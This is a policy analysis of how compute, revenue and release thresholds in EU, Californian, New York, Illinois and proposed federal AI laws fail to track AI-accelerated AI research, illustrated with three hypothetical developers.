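# Why compute, revenue and release triggers in AI laws miss the acceleration of AI research

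## Legal triggers and research acceleration: the terms and the claim

Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois govern the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and bind only the few developers that can afford to train them, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These "frontier" models are the largest general-purpose systems. Which developers must act, and when, depends on measurable facts: how much computing power went into a model, how much money its developer earns, and whether outsiders can use it. Each of these is a legal trigger, a fact that makes a legal duty apply once it is true.

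Developers now give a growing share of AI research to their own models. Critics of AI laws object that none of the usual triggers is set off when those models sharply speed up the research. A company's technology could then advance several times faster while its legal duties stayed the same. Whether the objection is right depends on the kind of trigger and developer.

### Coverage triggers and duty triggers

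A coverage trigger determines which developers or models a law binds. A duty trigger determines when a covered developer must do something, such as publish, report or wait. Labor law often has the same structure. A statute may bind only employers with more than a hundred staff (the coverage trigger) and require them to give notice when they plan mass layoffs (the duty trigger).

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has two coverage triggers, one based on compute and one on revenue. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or begins to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (FLOP). It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Any frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model and report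 critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

Some accounts of SB 53 leave out its lower tier, which covers developers below the revenue line. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the law as covering only developers above that line. The error matters here because a company with an enormous model and no sales falls into the omitted tier.

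The duty triggers in SB 53 vary. A release triggers the transparency report and an incident triggers the incident report, while the yearly review of the framework and the summaries on internal use follow a schedule. A large frontier developer must have a framework because of its size alone. One fact can also both classify a model and trigger a duty. Under the EU's AI Act, a training run above 10^25 operations puts a model in the class with "systemic risk" and requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

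An argument about one kind of trigger proves little about the other. Even if SB 53 covers Google, it may not require Google to do anything new when its research speeds up. A developer may also be covered by a law whose release duties miss its unreleased model.

### Research acceleration and the acceleration factor

Research acceleration is the increase in a developer's rate of AI progress caused by its own AI systems. The acceleration factor measures this as the rate of progress with AI help divided by the rate without it, with other inputs held equal. A factor of 1 means AI makes no difference, and a factor of 3 means a developer makes in four months the progress that would otherwise take a year. A company that triples its computing budget and progresses three times as fast may still have a factor close to 1, because the extra computing could account for the speedup.

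Progress is also different from output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the code that a typical engineer there merged per day in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times the 2024 level, with the caveat that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even a true eightfold gain in coding would not make research eight times faster, because of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law: the steps that nobody has sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole speeds up by

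1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a project needs six months of coding and six months of waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, it takes a year. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, it takes about three weeks, but the whole project still takes 6.75 months, an acceleration factor of about 1.8. To reach a factor of 3, AI would have to speed up roughly three-quarters of the work eightfold.

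Recursive self-improvement is a narrower idea than acceleration. It is a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had not reached the full loop. But research can accelerate greatly while people still choose its directions and judge the results, so a legal trigger that applied only once the loop was complete could miss a good deal of acceleration.

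### The laws in December 2026

The table covers four enacted laws and one federal bill. For the enacted laws, most of the lines and dates come from a side-by-side summary by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The federal row follows the text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced.

| Law | Compute line | Revenue line | Event that starts the main duties | Status in December 2026 |
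|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on models with systemic risk | 10^25 operations; the Commission can also designate models below it | None | Meeting the compute line or learning that a model will meet it (notice); placing the model on the market (model report) | Duties apply since August 2, 2025; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | $500 million in the preceding calendar year, for the fuller duties | Becoming a large frontier developer (framework); release (transparency report); every three months by default (internal-use summary) | In force since January 1, 2026 |
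| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Same as California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Same as California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
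| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | 10^26 operations | None | Starting a training run (federal testing program); release, which the bill forbids to developers that do not take part | In Senate committee; not law |

"Placing on the market" is the EU term for first making a model or system available in the Union. The model report in the EU row comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how developers can comply with the Act. A lower EU threshold of 10^23 operations triggers only documentation and copyright duties, as CSIS notes.

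The three state rows look alike because the later laws follow California's. On March 27, 2026, New York's governor signed amendments that aligned the RAISE Act with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's main addition is a registration requirement. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same rule.

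Newer proposals depart from this pattern. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, keeps a compute threshold but defines a large developer as one that, over the preceding 36 months, earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. California's SB 27, a bill of December 7, 2026, would directly limit the use of compute for AI research (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026).

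### Two forms of the criticism

The strong form of the criticism is that the triggers never fire for a developer whose research is accelerating. Such a company could keep its best model in-house, use it to develop the next one, and have no duties to the public under these laws. The weaker form is that the triggers do fire, but only once and for reasons other than acceleration. A company crosses the compute and revenue thresholds because it has become big, and from then on the law binds it in the same way whether its acceleration factor is 1, 3 or 10.

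The strong form of the claim is false if even one developer whose research is accelerating has a legal duty. Such examples don't refute the weaker form, which is false only if some duty begins, or becomes stricter, because research has sped up.

Critics sometimes shift from one form of the claim to the other. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, mostly defend something close to the weaker form. They focus on internal deployment, in which a company uses its own model for real work without giving outsiders access. On the federal bill they go further and find no means of enforcement at all against systems that stay inside the company. But the bill's penalty clause is broader than they suggest. It sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part in the testing program, and the same fine for simply failing to take part. Whether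 the clause reaches purely internal models is still open, because a developer might argue that such a model is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", as the bill's definition of a covered developer requires.

The same bill shows how the weaker form can hold even where the drafters had research automation in mind. The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan that summarizes test results on, among other things, "automated AI development capabilities", but no developer's duties would depend on what the tests find about those capabilities.

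Duties that run on the calendar become less effective as the factor rises. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the safety framework, and at a factor of 3 a developer makes three years of progress, at the old pace, between reviews. Release duties partly offset this, because a company that accelerates and sells its models will probably release more of them, and each new frontier model requires a transparency report. But the number of reports depends on the product schedule, so a company that released less while its research sped up would file fewer.

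### Developers A, B and C

We can test each trigger separately by considering three hypothetical developers. AI has tripled the pace of research at all three, so each has an acceleration factor of 3.

- Developer A sells its models widely, earns billions of dollars a year and trains above 10^26 operations.
- Developer B trains at the same scale but sells nothing. It lives on investors' money and keeps its models to itself.
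- Developer C stays below 10^26 operations, sells nothing, and advances through better algorithms.

The factor is the same for all of them, so acceleration cannot explain any difference in their legal position. The useful test of the weaker form is to compare A before and after its research sped up.

The state laws cover the three companies differently. A meets the definition of a large frontier developer in all three states, so the strong form is false for the kind of company that leads the field today. B is a frontier developer but not a large one, so whether the strong form is true for B depends on what the lower tier requires of a company that never releases anything. The state laws don't cover C at all, so the strong form is true for C.

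California's legislators acknowledged this last gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. In his veto message, which CSIS quotes, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove at least as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted.

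European law is less clear for B and C. Its compute threshold is ten times lower, so C may well be above it. The European Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to its *Article 51* page. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute prints alongside Article 52, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and neither B nor C places anything on the market.

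### What makes a trigger administrable

Even a trigger that tracked acceleration perfectly would be useless if no regulator could apply it. SB 53 provides some criteria for judging whether a trigger is administrable. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training or release that the law will cover it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. This report adds three more criteria: whether the trigger is hard to evade, whether it is narrow, and whether it can be proved in court that a company met it.

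- It is clear. Two people with the same facts should reach the same answer. A revenue figure does well here. "Research has accelerated" does badly until someone specifies which research, and compared with what.
- Someone can observe it in time. The AI Act's Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, points out that training takes considerable planning, including the allocation of computing resources in advance, so a provider can know early that a model will cross the line. The acceleration factor has no such early sign, and half of it is a rate of progress without AI help that no longer exists for anyone to measure.
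- It is hard to game. The state laws add in the revenue of affiliates, which defeats the simplest dodge, moving sales to a sister company. A trigger built on the share of code that AI writes would invite disputes over what counts as code and who counts as its author.
- It is narrow enough to spare others. The findings in SB 53 mention the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and New York's act exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. Ordinary software firms also work faster with AI, and a loose definition of acceleration would sweep them in.
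- It can stand up in court. In New York the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and a developer facing such a claim will contest the facts. A judge can check revenue against audited accounts. To decide whether a company's acceleration factor passed 3 in a particular month, the same judge would have to choose between rival experts, most of whose data would come from the company itself.

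## Training-compute thresholds

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards. Every law in the table above has a compute threshold because few other facts about an AI model are as easy to establish. But these thresholds count the operations that go into a single model and leave out most of the research behind it.

### How to count training compute

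A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer runs a forward pass through the model to predict what comes next, then a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass takes about four. This gives the usual rule of thumb:

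training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters on 1.67 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26, which is the threshold in the state laws. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters go into the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the same training would take about 10^25 operations.

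Regulators can also estimate training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 50,000 chips perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in five million seconds, or 58 days. A regulator who doubts a developer's figure can check it against this estimate.

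Legislators must also define what counts as training. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for good answers) or other material modification by the developer. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act is somewhat broader, counting all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including the generation of synthetic data (training text that another model writes). Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

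Neither California's definition nor the EU recital mentions the experiments that came before a model or the work the model does once it is finished.

### From 10^26 to 10^25

The 10^26 figure comes from President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report models above that threshold to the federal government. No publicly known model had reached it at the time. The order also covered computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that theoretical speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The law firm Fenwick pointed out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a developer might avoid the cluster rules by spreading its training over several sites. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the EU had adopted a lower threshold of 10^25.

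California's first attempt, SB 1047, started with a more flexible test. Mowshowitz recounts in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that an early version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model expected to be about as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The legislature deleted the second criterion and added a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million. The deleted clause would have kept the law's reach constant as training methods improved, because it would still have covered a model that reached the same abilities with less computing. But it would have been hard to administer, because a developer would have had to predict its model's abilities and compare them with those of a hypothetical model from 2024.

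Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him asking whether regulation should depend on cost and computing operations at all, or on a system's actual risks. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 was written to carry out their recommendations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, dropped the cost test and added the revenue test.

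Since then, the compute used to train leading models has risen, while proposed thresholds have fallen. Leading models now take roughly 10^27 operations to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal law with a threshold of 10^25. California's AB 1, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, 2026, would lower the state's threshold to the same figure, as Mowshowitz notes.

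### Experiments

The laws apply the compute test to one model at a time. A developer could train 10,000 experimental models with 10^22 operations each, enough to train a billion-parameter model on 1.67 trillion tokens. Together the models would use 10^26 operations, as much as a frontier model, but each would use only a ten-thousandth of the threshold. If the developer trained nothing larger, the state laws would never apply to it.

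Experiments are a large part of AI research. Researchers test a new design or a new mix of data on small models, then use what works in a large one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and other research, and only a minority went to the final training runs of released models.

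Research acceleration could push that balance further towards experiments, because AI systems that write code and analyze results can run many more of them. A company with 10^27 operations to spend in a year might at first put 40% of them, or 4 × 10^26, into one final training run. Later, its AI researchers might have so many promising ideas that it puts 95% into experiments and leaves 5 × 10^25 for the final run. The company would then be doing more research than before, but its new model would be below California's threshold. It would still be a frontier developer because it has already trained a frontier model, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for the new one.

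That is an extreme case, and a company that sells its models has good commercial reasons to keep its final runs large. But the case shows that the compute test can respond in the wrong direction.

Lawmakers could instead add up all the compute a developer uses for research in a year. California's SB 27 would need such a count because it would cap the share of compute that goes to AI research. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would also let a government body require limits on the inputs to frontier development. A yearly total would cover the developer with 10,000 small models, but it would not measure acceleration, because a company's total compute stays the same if AI helps it learn three times as much from each experiment.

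### Inference

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU Act, Biden's revoked order and the United Kingdom's emerging voluntary code, and finds that none of them attaches any obligation to inference, the running of a trained model. The compute thresholds in the three state laws have the same limitation.

Training compute can therefore understate what a model can do. A model that reasons for longer, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer, can outperform a larger model that answers at once. Ansari illustrates this with a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in a model that compensates with more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, and the actual trade-off between training and inference compute varies from task to task.

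The other consequence, which has more to do with research acceleration, is that the compute AI agents use to do research doesn't count towards the threshold. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, and they do their research through inference. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. Suppose 10,000 agents run on a model with 10^12 active parameters and each writes 50 tokens a second for a year. Together they write about 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, which takes roughly 3 × 10^25 operations, excluding the text they read. A developer could therefore run the equivalent of a very large research staff for a year with about a third of the compute in a 10^26-operation training run.

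European law has a partial exception, because it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. If the agents spend the year writing training text for the next model, their compute counts towards that model's total, but it doesn't count if they spend the year inventing a better training method, which might speed up progress more.

Some of the other loopholes that Ansari lists are narrower under the state laws. Drawing on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari notes that a developer can fine-tune a smaller pretrained model, reuse parts of existing models or expand a model it already has. California's definition covers at least some of these methods because it adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run. Such a rule cannot cover inference, which requires no further training.

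A law might count inference directly. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and finds that 15 already have a commercial technical basis. The ratings are one person's judgment, although a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. Ansari also assumes that the deployer cooperates. This is a serious limitation when a company uses its own model for research, because the developer, deployer and user are then the same company, which may also own the data center.

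Even honestly reported figures would be hard to interpret, because a company with hundreds of millions of customers uses an enormous amount of inference to answer their questions. A trigger based on total inference would mostly detect popular products, so the law would have to separate research from everything else the models do.

### Algorithmic progress

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. In *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) defends the use of compute in regulation but acknowledges that such gains make a fixed threshold less effective over time. Faster AI research would speed up this decline.

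Suppose that a capability takes 10^26 operations today and that methods normally improve threefold each year. After t years the same capability takes

10^26 / 3^(a × t)

operations, where a is the acceleration factor. After one year at the normal pace, the figure is 10^26 / 3, or 3.3 × 10^25. If research goes three times as fast, the developer fits three years of gains into one. The figure then falls to 10^26 / 27, or 3.7 × 10^24.

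| Time from now | Compute needed at a factor of 1 | Compute needed at a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.8 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

The table probably overstates how fast the compute requirement would fall, because it assumes that the whole speedup goes into training methods and that it lasts. Experiments also need computing power, which AI help doesn't increase, and some methods save compute only in very large models. Still, faster research would clearly bring the requirement down sooner. A tenfold fall, from the American threshold to the European one, takes about 25 months at the normal pace and a little over eight months at three times that pace.

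Changes in how developers train models have also weakened the link between compute and capability. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-4o. Compute for reasoning training was then growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pretraining grew four- to fivefold a year. Growth that fast can't continue once reasoning training takes up most of a run, because it can then grow only as fast as the whole budget. The laws count both kinds of compute equally, though an operation spent on reasoning training may add more capability than one spent on pretraining.

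How much the erosion matters depends on which danger a law is meant to address. A threshold that covers the largest training runs will mostly apply to the right companies if the concern is the new capabilities of the most capable models. But if the concern is a fixed capability, such as automating most of AI research, a threshold that was right at first will become too high. Once that capability takes less compute than the threshold, a company can have it without being covered by the law.

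### Above the line

A company that trains a model with 10^27 operations is already ten times over the 10^26 threshold, so faster research can't make it cross that threshold again. Faster research can add to the company's obligations only through duties that apply to each new model.

A provider must notify the European Commission of every model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. If a company responds to faster research by training three such models a year instead of one, it will have to submit three notices.

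But the number of notices the Commission receives is a poor measure of acceleration. It would stay the same if a company kept to one large model a year but made each one a much bigger advance.

A series of thresholds, at 10^26, 10^27, 10^28 and so on, would at least give developers new ones to cross as models grow. At the growth rate Epoch AI gives for pretraining, a developer would cross one roughly every year and a half. But a developer that improved its methods while holding training compute constant would never reach the next threshold.

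### The case for compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds don't claim that the thresholds measure risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute is currently the most suitable way to identify general-purpose models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. It correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, also treats the threshold as an initial filter. On this view, a model that crosses the threshold should be examined more closely, and the findings should determine what its developer must do.

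Training compute can be measured early, so a threshold based on it can apply before a potentially dangerous model exists. This is an advantage over capability tests, which can only begin once there is a model to test. The threshold also doesn't depend on sales or release, so it covers a company that keeps its best model to itself.

A high threshold also exempts most companies. Transformer calls compute thresholds the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation, since a startup or university that trains small models can see at once that the rules don't apply to it. If a law instead required every developer to assess its models' "actual risks", thousands would have to do the assessment just to learn they were exempt.

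Algorithmic progress also weakens the filter less than the table above might suggest. Leading developers usually use a more efficient method to build a better model with as much compute as they can afford, rather than to build last year's model more cheaply. The largest training runs have therefore kept growing even as methods have improved, and the companies at the frontier have stayed above the threshold. The filter weakens mainly for companies behind the frontier.

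*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), from Newsom's expert group, similarly calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises lawmakers to decide first what a policy should achieve and then choose a threshold that fits. It also recommends ways to revise thresholds over time, including replacing the metric if necessary. Changing a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would not address research acceleration, because training compute does not measure how fast a developer is improving its models.

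The filter argument is convincing for coverage triggers. A law needs an easy way to exclude the many developers that pose little risk, and compute does this well. But a filter is useful only if the duties it leads to depend on the right facts. None of the defenses above gives a reason to expect a company's duties to change when its research speeds up, because the threshold was never meant to do that. Critics who want to abolish compute thresholds for this reason go too far. Their argument supports adding a duty trigger for the companies that the threshold already covers.

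### The dispute over 10^25

Most of the political argument in late 2026 has been about where to set the threshold. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer also earns more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The proposal names AI-accelerated AI development as one of four catastrophic risks.

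In October a bill that Anthropic had drafted began to circulate in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to its 10^25 threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but argued that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes, he argued that smaller firms would find the costs harder to absorb than well-funded laboratories would. AI safety advocates, by contrast, complained that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise it.

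Sacks is right that the line is low. It is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, and the cost of reaching it will keep falling. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. A single company can account for many of these models, but the forecast supports the idea that a fixed line covers more developers each year.

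Whether startups would have to comply depends on the rest of the definition. Under the June formula, a startup could train a model with well over 10^25 operations and remain exempt if its revenue and research spending stayed below the other two thresholds. Sacks's objection is strong against a bill that relies on compute alone but much weaker against one that keeps a size test, since few startups spend $1 billion on research.

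As an alternative, Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. With leading models at about 10^27, the threshold would now be near 10^26. This would address Sacks's concern about startups, but it would make the law less able to reach a small company with very efficient methods, because the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, while the compute that such a company needed would fall.

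A lower threshold covers some of these companies sooner, but the benefit is shorter when research moves faster. By the table's figures, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets about two years of algorithmic progress at the normal rate, but only eight months if progress is three times as fast.

### The compute test for developers A, B and C

Developer A is above the compute threshold both before and after its research speeds up, so regulators cannot tell from the threshold that anything has changed. The weaker form of the criticism is correct for A.

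The compute test works best for Developer B. It covers B as soon as a large training run begins, which no test based on sales or release could do. After that, B is in the same position as A.

The state laws do not cover Developer C, and faster AI research makes this gap more serious. Suppose C trains its models with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the American threshold. At the normal pace of algorithmic progress, C would need between seven and eight months to match what a model trained at the threshold can do today. If research were three times as fast, C would need about two and a half months, and it would still have no duties under the state laws. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover C for as long as it kept training at this scale, provided the law had no revenue or spending test that exempted it.

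## Revenue tests

Under the California, New York and Illinois laws, a company that has crossed the compute threshold faces the heavier duties only if it is a large frontier developer, meaning that its gross revenues, including those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million "in the preceding calendar year". The test is easy to apply and covers the companies that lead the field. But it exempts laboratories that rely on investors' money from those duties, and it does not track the pace of research.

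### What the $500 million includes

Gross revenue is what a company takes in before subtracting costs, so a developer that loses billions of dollars a year can still count as large. According to *More on SB 53*, the California law counts company-wide revenue, not just revenue from AI. A supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales would become a large frontier developer when it began training a model above 10^26 operations, even if it never sold access to the model. If the chain only used other companies' models, it would not be a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes of New York's act.

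AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. An investor's revenue therefore counts only if the investor has control. The law doesn't define control, but a minority shareholder usually doesn't have it. The investment itself doesn't count either, because ordinary accounting treats it as capital, so a laboratory could sell $5 billion of its own shares in a year and still have no revenue.

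### Duties above and below the line

The table combines the duties in SB 53, the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) and the Illinois bill as published by the Illinois General Assembly.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a model | Yes: basic facts such as languages and intended uses | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
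| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and none about following their own framework |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers (California and Illinois) | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish, follow and review a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | No | Yes |
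| File a disclosure statement (New York and Illinois) | No | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor every year (Illinois, from 2028) | No | Yes |
| Pay civil penalties for violations | No | Yes |

The last row weakens several of the others. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law, but none of the three laws sets a fine for it. In California, however, staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can sue a frontier developer of any size that retaliates against them for reporting a danger, and a court can order the company to stop the retaliation.

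Developer B, which trains a frontier model but never releases one, never has to publish a transparency report. It must still report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and, in California and Illinois, protect whistleblowers. The strong form of the criticism is therefore false for B as the laws are written, but it is close to true in practice because B could ignore most of these duties without risking a fine under the laws that impose them.

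### The time lag

Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a fast-growing developer takes on its heavier duties late. Suppose a company that trains above 10^26 operations earns $300 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026. Its status in 2026 is based on the $300 million, so it doesn't count as large until January 1, 2027. If its 2026 sales came in evenly, it passed the $500 million threshold at the end of March and kept its lighter duties for another nine months. With an acceleration factor of 3, it would make as much progress in those nine months as in 27 months at the old pace.

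The lag can last almost a year if a company's revenue passes $500 million early in January. A company whose sales collapse also still counts as large until the year ends.

SB 53 gives newly large developers no grace period. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies near the thresholds to prepare well in advance. Illinois allows a little more time for its audit, which becomes mandatory on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

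One benefit of the lag is that a developer's revenue status stays fixed for the whole calendar year, so the company can know which duties apply before it trains or releases a model. A test based on the latest twelve months of sales would respond sooner, but a company's duties could then change halfway through a training run.

### Why sales don't track the pace of research

Faster research should lead to better models, which should attract more customers. But the revenue comes after the research, and only if the company sells the models. Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to the pace of research, such as better marketing or a popular app.

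Research and revenue compete for the same chips, so in the short run one can rise while the other falls. Suppose a developer earning $600 million a year moves a quarter of the chips that serve its customers to research. If revenue falls in proportion, it drops to $450 million. After a full calendar year at that level, the company would no longer count as large, and putting more into research would have freed it from most of its duties.

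The leading companies' revenue is too far above the threshold for this to happen. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its status in 2026 depends on its 2025 revenue, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 alone was nearly three times the yearly threshold, so the strong form of the criticism is false for Anthropic.

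Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold without adding any duties under the revenue test, because the state laws have no tier above $500 million. Adding a higher tier wouldn't make the test detect acceleration. Any revenue test would treat two companies that each earned $20 billion a year alike, even if one had an acceleration factor of 1.2 and the other a factor of 3.

### Laboratories without revenue

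Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the best-known developer with no sales. Former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026), reports that SSI has no revenue and no plans to sell AI products in the near future. By July 2026, SSI had raised $7 billion, and its LinkedIn page listed 33 people.

That month the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI, which press reports put at $5 billion. SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Before the deal, SSI relied mainly on Google's chips and was valued at about $32 billion (余, 2026, *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*). A $5 billion stake in a company of that value is far from a majority, so Nvidia's enormous revenue probably doesn't count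 towards SSI's.

SSI keeps its research secret, so outsiders don't know whether it has begun training a model above 10^26 operations, but it could certainly afford to. The run in the previous section, 50,000 H100 chips for 58 days, takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, or 2% of the $7 billion. The state laws don't cover SSI unless it has started such a run, and even then it has only the lower-tier duties.

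It is also unknown how much SSI's own models speed up its research, so the company shows that a well-funded laboratory can fall below the revenue threshold, but not that one with accelerating research has done so. SSI may not stay below the threshold, since Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that a first product might be close. But if SSI began selling in early 2027 and took in $600 million that year, it would not count as large until January 1, 2028.

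Other investors are making similar bets. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes a laboratory that raised $1 billion in nine months at a $6 billion valuation, with no product and no customers. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about seven training runs of 10^26 operations. Still, the companies with the most computing power for research are mostly those with the most revenue, so the exemption probably matters for only a few developers today.

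### Why legislators chose revenue

California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year, aiming for the upper tier to cover "well-resourced frontier developers". Revenue is a proxy for resources. It works for most companies, which already record it for tax and accounting, but it fails for a company like SSI, which has billions of dollars and no sales.

According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill would cover, and replaced it with yearly recommendations from the department, so only the legislature can close the gap.

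Protecting startups is the best argument for the test. A young company with few sales may have no compliance staff, and the framework and the audit would cost it proportionally more than they cost Google. The test does much less for universities. A large research university takes in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, so one that trained a frontier model would probably count as a large frontier developer under California's SB 53. The law lacks New York's exemption for universities, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Universities avoid the California law's requirements mainly because they don't train models that large.

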